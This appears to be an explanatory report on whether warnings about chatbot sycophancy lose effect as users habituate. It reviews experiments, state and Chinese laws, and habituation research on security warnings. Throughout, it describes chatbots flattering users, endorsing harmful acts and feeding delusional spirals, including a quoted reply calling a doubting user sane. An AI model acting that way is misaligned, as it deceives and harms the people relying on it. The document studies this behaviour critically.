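# Do sycophancy warnings in AI chatbots stop working as users get used to them?

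## What sycophancy warnings are and who wants them

Sycophancy, in artificial intelligence, is a system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users when this is not warranted. A sycophancy warning is a notice about that tendency inside the chatbot. It may be general ("this chatbot may agree with you too readily") or concern one conversation. Since late 2025, US state officials have pressed the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots to keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently on screen. No published study appears to have followed users of a sycophancy warning through months of daily use, so it is unknown whether the warning would still influence them. The available evidence comes from short experiments with chatbots and from fields where people see warnings for years, chiefly web browsing and hospital care.

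In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example of sycophancy in which a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they said. They call this social sycophancy, which means affirming a person, their actions and their self-image rather than agreeing with a factual claim. Users can't look up whether it was fair to keep a friend waiting out of spite, as they could look up a fact.

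Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers adjust a model towards the answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. The company traced the problem to a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

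In looping, a user and a chatbot keep reinforcing the same belief; in the extreme case this becomes a delusional spiral. In a letter to AI companies, 42 US Attorneys General (2025), the chief law officers of their states and territories, quote several chatbot replies of this kind. When one user began to call out what was happening, the chatbot answered that this was "how I know you're sane", turning a doubt that could have ended the loop into another reason to believe.

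### The evidence of harm

The letter lists the most serious cases, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and hospitalizations for psychosis. Most of these accounts come from press reports and lawsuits. They justify alarm, but they do not show how common such conversations are or what the same people would have done without a chatbot.

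Cheng and colleagues measured a milder harm under controlled conditions. They first put 11,587 queries to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and counted how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. About 2,000 of the queries came from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful acts such as deception, forging signatures and self-harm, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

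Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In the most lifelike one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse or to dispute the participant's conduct. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than those who had talked to the disputing one. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by about half a point (10%). The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma. Participants in the live chats also rated the endorsing chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

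The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the gap combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Each participant had one encounter with the chatbot, and the main measures were judgments and intentions immediately afterwards. But participants were randomly assigned to one of the two chatbots, and the direction was the same in all three experiments, so the experiments are much stronger evidence than the case reports that sycophancy changes how people judge themselves.

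Users are also bad at spotting sycophancy, which is perhaps the best argument for a warning. Bo and colleagues had 24 machine-learning novices repair two faulty models, one with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The novices did worse with the agreeable chatbot. Yet 71% reported no difference between the two, and on average they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. The sample is small, and the researchers designed the agreeable chatbot to agree without effusive praise, which presumably made its sycophancy harder to notice. But users who cannot tell a compliant chatbot from a corrective one need something else to alert them. Cheng and colleagues likewise suggest "transparency cues" that draw users' attention to sycophantic tendencies.

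### Five kinds of warning

Warnings differ in what makes them appear and in how far they interrupt.

A static banner has fixed wording and stays on screen whatever the chatbot says. ChatGPT and Claude have long had something close to one, a small-print notice near the input box that the chatbot can make mistakes. A sycophancy banner would put a notice in the same place that the chatbot may agree too readily.

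A timed reminder appears after a set period of use, regardless of what has been said in the conversation. OpenAI added break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and several laws now require reminders in companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations.

An ambient indicator stays at the edge of the user's attention and changes with the conversation without interrupting it. For example, a small coloured meter beside the chat could shift from green to amber as the replies grow more one-sided. None of the big chatbots seems to offer one.

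A triggered warning appears only when a detector, typically a second program that scans the conversation, flags a problem. Chatbots already show users who write about suicide a notice with the number of a crisis line. A sycophancy warning would appear under a reply that the detector had classed as flattery.

A blocking warning is one the user must answer before going on. Web browsers use these warnings for dangerous sites, loading the page only after the user clicks through. A chatbot could hold back its next reply until the user chose between carrying on and hearing the opposite case. A timed reminder or triggered warning can also be a blocking one if it covers the chat until the user dismisses it.

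Products today use static banners, timed reminders and triggered warnings, but these address factual error, long sessions and suicide. Labels about sycophancy have so far appeared mainly in short experiments.

### What officials have asked for

The attorneys general sent their letter on 9 December 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI. Two of its sixteen requests concern warnings to users. In item 4, the attorneys general ask for a static banner, with clear and conspicuous warnings "permanently viewable on the same screen that a person provides inputs". The warnings would be about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs". The item does not mention sycophancy, so a company could arguably comply with a much vaguer warning. In item 10, they ask companies to notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they were exposed to potentially harmful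 sycophantic or delusional outputs. Companies would need to detect such outputs to do this, so item 10 is a request for triggered warnings, or at least for messages after the fact.

The signatories represent 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and they wanted commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The letter carries weight because the signatories can sue, though it is not itself a law. They argue in it that existing state law already requires companies to warn users of applicable risks.

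Legislators have mostly taken other approaches, either requiring reminders that the chatbot is a machine or banning flattery outright. New York was early to require reminders. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to notify users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and then at least every three hours while it continues. The rule covers users of any age and took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

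California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, sets the same interval but applies more narrowly. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, operators must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law repeals SB 243's provisions for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its obligations begin only on 1 July. On a plain reading, the three-hour reminder therefore lapses for six months, though a court or regulator might read the transition differently.

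The replacement drops the fixed interval. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), calls for usage reminders and for disclosures "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". Operators must repeat the notice that the child is dealing with an AI "periodically during extended interactions". By default, a session ends after one hour and a day's use ends after two. Operators must also take reasonable measures against praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". By January 2028, and every two years after that, they must test with samples of children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. This testing requirement is unusual because it calls for evidence about users, but people who can find a feature in a test session may not still look at it in their sixth month of use.

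New York's newer law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), forbids operators to give minors a companion chatbot whose outputs "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It does not require a warning or set an interval for one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The bill defines many terms, but not sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins.

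Another New York bill, State Senate *S. 934--A*, was the closest any state has come to requiring a static banner for everyone. It would have made the owners and operators of generative AI systems display a conspicuous notice that outputs "may be inaccurate". The legislature passed it almost unanimously. Governor Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, objecting to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would also have covered artistic content and might have conflicted with constitutional protections for speech (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A sycophancy banner on every chatbot would presumably meet the same objection.

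Twelve US states had companion bot laws in September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Some require this only at the start, while others require repeated or persistent notices.

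China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services come closer to addressing sycophancy. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that Article 8 prohibits "excessively catering to users" and that Article 18 requires providers to display a pop-up about the AI origin of the content when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. The rules also require a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. Latham & Watkins lists this among the duties towards dependent users, whereas Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes it as applying to users of any age. The rules exclude work assistants, educational services and question-answering tools, so they don't cover a work assistant that flatters someone's business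 plan.

### From noticing to acting

All these notices repeat. A New Yorker who opens a companion app every day will get about 365 start-of-day notices a year, and the law allows them all to be identical. The banner in item 4 would be visible every time the user typed a message.

People respond less and less to things that repeat without consequence. Someone who moves into a room with a ticking clock soon stops noticing it, though they can still hear it if they listen for it. Psychologists call this weakening response habituation when it isn't caused by tired senses or muscles. Habituation is the main reason to doubt that a permanent warning keeps working.

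It is not the only reason, however. A warning helps only if the user notices it, reads it, believes it, applies it to the conversation at hand and acts on it, for instance by asking for the opposite view or by talking to a friend before sending an angry message. The share of users who act is the product of the shares who get through each step, out of those who reach it. If each share were 80%, a number chosen only for illustration, about 33% of users would act on the warning (0.8⁵). If habituation cut noticing to 20% and left the other steps alone, the figure would fall to about 8%. But if a better design made every user notice the warning, the figure would rise only to about 41%, because users would still drop out at the other four steps.

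Habituation affects the first step, and other failures affect the later ones. A user who has seen a detector flag several sensible replies has grounds to disbelieve the next flag. A user may also accept that chatbots flatter people but not think that this reply is flattery. Most novices in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw no difference between the two chatbots, which suggests that this can easily happen with a general banner that doesn't point to a particular reply. The last step requires people to act against something they enjoy, judging by how much Cheng and colleagues' participants liked the chatbot that took their side.

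One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is directly relevant to the reminders that New York and California chose. In a study of 801 participants, they told some that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply as lower in quality, which suggests they had noticed and believed what they were told. Yet the sycophantic reply shifted their judgment of who was in the right about as much as it did for participants who thought a person had written it. Participants read only one reply about an imagined dilemma, and the reminder laws also have other aims, such as keeping lonely users from mistaking a chatbot for a friend. But as protection against flattery, "you are talking to an AI" seems to fail even when the reminder is new and people believe it. Participants weren't told about the AI's tendency to flatter,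 and a warning about that tendency might work better.

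## What a sycophancy warning does the first time

A warning can lose its effect through habituation only if it had an effect at first. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, measured the initial effect of a warning close to the static banner that the attorneys general requested. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed answers from 2,610 of them. Each participant had experienced a conflict resembling one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone used the same chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any step, such as an apology, unless the user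 asked about one.

The groups differed only in the banner displayed above the chat throughout. A control group had no banner. The AI disclosure read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The harm banner used the same words and added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

Ibrahim and colleagues report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, and the largest effect in this experiment was 0.18. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a randomly chosen person without the banner would report more trust than one with it about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

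The two banners that mentioned sycophancy made the chatbot look slightly worse. Moral trust, roughly whether the chatbot seemed honest and well-meaning, fell by 0.18 with the sycophancy banner and 0.16 with the harm banner. Trust in its performance and its perceived objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either banner. How likely participants said they were to use the chatbot again fell by 0.15 with the sycophancy banner and 0.11 with the harm banner. Some of these results are fragile on their own, since the drop in performance trust under the sycophancy banner only just reached statistical significance, but both banners lowered all four measures. Neither changed how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. The AI disclosure had no measurable effect, which fits Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that a flattering reply works about as well when people think an AI wrote it.

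For users, the banners' effect on their judgment matters most. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how right they thought they had been, and whether they intended to repair the conflict by apologizing, making things better or changing something about themselves. A useful warning would make participants less convinced they were right and more willing to repair the conflict.

| Banner | Outcome | d compared with no banner | 95% confidence interval | Largest benefit within the interval |
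|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Belief in being right | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 | 0.15 |
| Sycophancy banner | Belief in being right | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 | 0.19 |
| Harm banner | Belief in being right | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.02 | 0.20 |
| AI disclosure | Willingness to repair | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sycophancy banner | Willingness to repair | +0.06 | −0.05 to +0.17 | 0.17 |
| Harm banner | Willingness to repair | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.09 | 0.09 |

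All six intervals include zero, so none of the banners had a statistically detectable effect on either outcome.

### How much the null result rules out

If the interval for a banner's effect includes zero, it may still include a worthwhile benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore preregistered d = 0.15 as the smallest effect they would count as meaningful. They would treat a banner as ineffective only if the largest benefit in its interval was smaller than that.

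By the paper's own rule, the experiment settles less than the title suggests. Only two of the six results clearly pass, those for the AI disclosure and the harm banner on willingness to repair. The interval for the AI disclosure's effect on belief in being right ends at the bound after rounding. The other three intervals cross the bound, one for the harm banner on belief in being right and two for the sycophancy banner, on both outcomes. The abstract's wording, that labels do not "reliably" reduce the influence, is therefore fair, but the statement in the results that none of the labels reduced it is too strong for the sycophancy banner.

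Even on the most optimistic reading of the banner results, though, the effect is modest. Answers on seven-point scales often have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points. If that holds here, a d of 0.20 would be a shift of 0.3 to 0.4 points, or roughly a third of the one-point gap that Cheng and colleagues found between their endorsing and disputing chatbots. Criticism accounts for part of that gap, so the banner might undo a larger share of the effect of flattery alone. That share is hard to work out because Ibrahim and colleagues had everyone talk to the sycophantic chatbot, with no neutral one for comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments that do include a neutral chatbot, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

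Ibrahim and colleagues also don't report how many participants read the banner, and their figures are averages over readers and non-readers. If only half read it, the effect among readers would be about twice as large as the table shows, and a more noticeable warning might do better. But the same correction would apply to trust, which clearly changed, while judgment hardly did.

### Seeing the chatbot differently and resisting it

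A warning can change what users think of a chatbot without changing its effect on their thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between perception and influence. For example, someone may finish a chat convinced that the chatbot was sycophantic and still feel surer that their sister owes them an apology.

Other researchers have found similar results. *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness* (Ye, Kraut and Rathje, 2026) reports two experiments and a pooled analysis of 3,982 people. Marvel and Ju (2026) tested labels in political discussions with sycophantic chatbots. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the labels did not reduce the chatbots' capacity to make people overconfident.

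The change in perception could still reduce people's exposure to flattery, since those who trust a flattering chatbot less may consult it less often. But the evidence for this so far is a small drop in paid participants' stated intention to consult the chatbot, measured minutes after their only conversation.

Training can do more than a banner because it can change what users type, and therefore what the chatbot answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 people with little chatbot experience four puzzles about ranking items by their usefulness for survival. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. They did two puzzles before the training and two after it. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people got general advice on writing prompts, while the other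 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

The sycophancy lesson changed the chatbot's advice. The odds that GPT-4o gave a user's mistaken item the same rank as the user had were about three-quarters lower than with the general advice. But users' mistaken items reappeared somewhere in the advice as often as before, and participants' final rankings did not improve detectably. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment tested extra lessons rather than the warning itself, and with 60 people it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. However, GPT-4o kept repeating users' errors after they had learned to ask for criticism, which suggests that people who follow good advice about prompting may still get flawed answers.

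### What a perfectly rational user would gain

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly, so carelessness or vanity can't explain why warnings fail in the simulation. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulated world they are. She starts out 50% sure of this and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a probability. Each round of conversation has four steps.

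1. The user voices an opinion, which the simulation draws at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she takes that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot collects two pieces of evidence, which can be thought of as two news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot mentions one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic reply picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The share of sycophantic replies, written π, can be anything from 0 to 1.
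4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins from there.

A naive user takes the chatbot to be impartial, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the false answer by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. That takes twelve more replies in favor of the false answer than against it, since 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

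The probability that an impartial chatbot produces such a run by chance is below 1%. With a chatbot that always flatters, half of all conversations end in a catastrophic spiral. The chatbot supports whichever opinion the user voices first, which makes her more likely to voice it again and get more support. This is the simplest form of looping, and it requires only that the chatbot agree with the latest message. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of eleven levels of π. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

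Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot would support it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that must tell the truth can still choose between its two headlines, so it supports her false opinion unless both headlines contradict it. It therefore supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user the equivalent of a very good warning. This informed user knows that the chatbot may flatter her and exactly how it would choose a flattering reply, but not how often it flatters. After every reply, she jointly revises her estimates of whether vaccines are safe and how sycophantic the chatbot is. If the chatbot agrees with whatever she says, she infers that it is sycophantic and discounts its evidence.

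In this model, the warning makes catastrophic spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy. The informed user's rate of catastrophic spirals, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, can't exceed about 1%, because a reasoner whose assumptions are correct is wrong in at most 1% of the cases in which she is 99% sure.

But her risk stays above the rate for an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic. If the chatbot agrees with her in the first few rounds, it may be flattering her, or she may be right. A chatbot that is honest at least half of the time provides real evidence, so ignoring it would be irrational. In an unlucky conversation, she voices the false opinion early, gets a few agreeable replies, and rationally becomes more confident in it, which makes her next messages more likely to invite the same replies. Once 60% or more of the replies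 are sycophantic, her risk falls again because the pattern becomes easy to spot.

Even when users are warned and the chatbot is barred from inventing evidence, spirals exceed the rate for an impartial chatbot once 20% of replies are sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot that sticks to the truth is more dangerous to a warned user than one that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because flattery is harder to detect in carefully selected facts than in invented evidence.

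Chandra and colleagues present the ideal user as an upper limit on how robust people can be expected to be. A real user gets one sentence on a banner, doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its replies and can't keep an exact tally of a hundred replies. They recount that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users whose delusional spirals became widely known, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiraling anyway. Even a small remaining risk can affect many people. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

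Under the model, a warning could also become more useful over time, because the informed user learns how sycophantic her chatbot is by watching it. The conversations in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment lasted eight turns, which left little time for that. Someone who had read a warning and then watched the chatbot praise fifty mediocre ideas might take the next compliment less seriously. But they would have to keep the warning in mind throughout, and habituation makes that doubtful.

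### A warning that reduced political persuasion

The strongest evidence that a short warning can reduce an AI's influence comes from two experiments on political persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In one, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 Americans discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed both models to change the participant's mind.

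Before the conversation, some participants read a paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in participants' views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some of those warned in the Grok experiment were also told which way the model would argue, but this made no significant difference.

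This result may be closer to the banner result than it looks. The political warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 8 points without a warning. That is a reduction of about a quarter, but Orchinik and Rand report a half because they calculated the percentage separately for each topic and persuasion strategy before pooling. Two points out of 100 correspond to about 0.12 points on a scale from one to seven. On that scale, if the standard deviation were 1.5 to 2 points, the sycophancy banner's d of −0.08 would be a shift of 0.12 to 0.16 points.

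So the paragraph and the banner may have moved people by similar amounts. Orchinik and Rand were more likely to detect a small shift because they asked for participants' views before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things, but it is a reason not to conclude that one kind of warning works and the other does nothing.

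The political warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, whereas the sycophancy banner lowered trust in the chatbot on screen. A warning can apparently reduce influence without making people more distrustful of AI in general, which would be an advantage because even a sycophantic chatbot can help people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it on average brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where there was a correct answer. A more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not reverse it on average. Users who responded to a banner by ignoring the chatbot altogether would lose that help.

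Labels also work against misinformation. Martel and Rand (2024) found that fact-checkers' warnings work even on people who distrust fact-checkers, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such labels reduce belief in false content and sharing of it. But the sycophancy banner applies to the whole chatbot rather than a particular post, and it usually concerns judgments that nobody can check rather than a claim that someone has checked.

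### Why flattery may be harder to resist

Resisting a persuader and resisting a flatterer may require different things, which would explain most of this evidence. Orchinik and Rand's models argued against participants' initial views, except where those views were near the middle of the scale. Participants who took the warning seriously could simply keep their original opinion, for which they presumably already had reasons. Taking a sycophancy warning seriously means considering that you were wrong, but the chatbot has told you little about the other side of the conflict, and the warning doesn't supply it. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely than non-sycophantic ones to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective.

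Marvel and Ju's result also suggests that whether the chatbot agrees with the user matters more than the subject. Their conversations were political, as Orchinik and Rand's were, but their chatbots were sycophantic and the labels did not work. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving people the same warning on the same political question and varying only whether the chatbot agrees with them.

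Wording may matter too. Psychologists have long argued that people resist when they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them, and Orchinik and Rand based their political warning on that idea. It attributes possible motives to the model, while "may agree with and validate you" describes a pleasant habit. The political warning was also longer, and participants read it before the conversation instead of seeing it displayed above the chat, so any of these features could explain the difference in results.

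One of three explanations Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that flattery works through feelings of being understood and cared for, which their banners left unchanged, while a warning works on deliberate judgment. They cite research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) on insincere flattery in marketing. According to HKUST, the researchers' university, 55 students in one study received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. Chan and Sengupta recorded the students' instant and considered reactions, then asked three days later about their attitudes to the store and whether they would buy there. According to the abstract, quoted in Improbable Research's *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), people discount a compliment with an obvious ulterior motive, but their favorable first reaction survives alongside the more sceptical judgment. The first reaction also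 has more influential consequences, according to the rest of the abstract, quoted in the American Marketing Association's *Even phony flattery helps close deals*.

This is a good reason to doubt that recognizing flattery makes a person immune to it, but it fits the chatbot result only partly. Chan and Sengupta studied what people thought of the flatterer, and the sycophancy banner did lower people's opinion of the chatbot. It did not detectably change their opinion of their own conduct, even though they gave that opinion in a considered answer to a direct question, where, by analogy with the leaflet study, a correction should show up. Perhaps people correct their view of the flatterer but forget to correct the view of themselves that the flattery encouraged.

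Ibrahim and colleagues' second explanation is that a general warning doesn't feel personally relevant. People readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Some of the novices in Bo and colleagues' experiment noticed that their two chatbots behaved differently, but attributed this entirely to their own prompting, including how much they knew about the subject. A triggered warning under a particular reply might correct that mistake. But Orchinik and Rand's general paragraph worked about as well as the version that disclosed what the model was about to do, so making a warning more specific may help less than expected. Their specific version, however, described the model's instructions, not the user's own susceptibility.

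The remaining suggestion is that a warning gives users a false sense of understanding the chatbot, which makes them rely on it more. The paper's own data offer little support for this. If this were the main cause, people who saw the sycophancy banner should have come away more sure of themselves, but the estimates lean slightly the other way.

Some users also know about the flattery and want it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many of these users had found ways to test the chatbot for sycophancy, such as proposing a deliberately bad business idea or putting the same question to a rival product. Some were exasperated and changed their prompts. Others, often people dealing with trauma, mental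 illness or isolation, sought out affirming replies for emotional support. People who discuss chatbots on Reddit are probably more alert to sycophancy than most, so we can't tell from the forum how common either attitude is. But users who have already noticed the flattery and come back for it learn nothing new from a warning banner, even the first time they see it.

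## How the brain and the eyes stop responding to a repeated warning

Users who learn something from a banner on the first day may stop noticing it by the hundredth. Scientists have described this kind of fading response since 1887, according to the review *Habituation to pain*. They worked out its basic pattern in animals long before anyone studied computer warnings.

In *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, Davis and Egger give the example of a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell. As the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far. Tired ears can't explain this, because the bell still sets off the same electrical activity at the first relay of the hearing pathway, and tired muscles can't explain it either, because a different stimulus still makes the cat turn fully. In 2009, Catharine Rankin and colleagues published a definition of habituation that excludes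 declines caused by either kind of fatigue.

In 1966, Thompson and Spencer listed nine regularities of habituation that hold across many species. The response usually falls steeply at first and then more slowly. It tends to return if the stimulus stops for a while (spontaneous recovery), but after each recovery it falls faster. Frequent or weak stimuli lose their effect sooner, while very strong ones may keep it. Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli (generalization).

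If these regularities carry over to chatbots, a static banner in small print is close to the worst case, because it is both weak and always there. Even after a response has disappeared, further repetitions can deepen the habituation and slow recovery. Someone who has overlooked a banner for six months would probably need a longer break from it than someone who stopped noticing it last week.

A user who has stopped responding to a warning may respond to a new one that differs enough from it. A strong, unrelated stimulus can also restore the response to the old warning. For example, if a mouse runs past the cat, the cat may turn towards the next ring of the bell. But this effect also weakens with repetition, so a mouse that ran past before every ring would soon make no difference.

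Experiments on rats complicate the case for making warnings rare. Davis found in 1970 that rats' startle response fell faster during a session when the sounds came at short intervals. But when he later tested all the rats at the same interval, those that had heard widely spaced sounds showed the larger lasting decline. The list of characteristics of habituation in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* also links more frequent stimulation to both faster decline and faster recovery. Users' response to a warning that appears once a day may therefore be slow to fade but also slow to recover.

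In one influential explanation, E. N. Sokolov proposed that the brain builds a model of what it has seen or heard and suppresses its response when the next stimulus matches. In 1970, Groves and Thompson added an opposing process, sensitization, in which new or intense stimuli strengthen the response. The observed response is the net result of the two. Davis and Egger caution that biologists have a poor understanding of the cell processes behind these effects in vertebrates, so predictions about warning banners have to rely on observed patterns of response.

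### Habituation, habit and choice

A user may ignore a warning out of habit rather than habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes habituation from habit, a learned sequence of actions that a cue triggers automatically. Someone who clicks "OK" the moment a box appears has a habit. Habituation requires no action and happens without awareness. A static banner can't create a clicking habit because it requires no click, but users can stop noticing it. A blocking warning, which users must dismiss before continuing, can lead to both habit and habituation.

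Users may also decide to ignore a warning. Herley argued in 2009 that people often have rational grounds for rejecting security advice, and they could have similar grounds for ignoring a sycophancy banner. The wording never changes, so someone who remembers the banner gains little by rereading it, and may still act on what it said.

These differences affect which design changes help. A more accurate warning may get people who had decided to ignore it to pay attention again, but it won't help those who no longer notice it. Moving the "OK" button may interrupt a clicking habit without making anyone read the text.

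### What scanners and eye trackers measure

People can't reliably report a process they are unaware of, so researchers have tried to observe habituation directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain, which changes with nerve cell activity. It divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres wide, so researchers can see which areas respond less when a picture reappears, an effect called repetition suppression. One theory is that the cells need time to recover, and another is that the brain has less to process when it expects the picture. Vance and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that both contribute.

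An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. People make fewer fixations on pictures they have seen before, even ones they don't consciously recognize, because memory supplies some of the information they would otherwise have to look for.

Neither measure shows directly whether a message got through. A familiar picture may simply take less work to understand.

### The scanner experiments

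A group at Brigham Young University has run several brain-imaging experiments on computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that the brain's visual areas responded much less the second time people saw a warning, and less still after that. EEJournal's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, mentions a "large overall drop" after 13 showings.

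Anderson and colleagues also tested a polymorphic warning, whose appearance changes between showings while its message stays the same. With repetition, the brain's response to it declined less than the response to a warning that always looked the same. Attention also declined less in a separate experiment, which inferred attention from mouse cursor movements. The group's 2016 article *From Warning to Wallpaper* describes both kinds of experiment, with 25 people in the scanner and 80 on their own computers.

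A single session can't show what happens overnight, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for five consecutive days, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The experiment appears in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* and again as the first of two studies in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*.

Each participant saw 40 different warnings four times a day, for three seconds each time, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. The researchers mixed in 100 pictures of ordinary software, 20 of them new each day. A tired participant would respond less to everything, including the new pictures, so comparing responses to the new pictures and the repeated warnings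 helped to separate habituation from fatigue.

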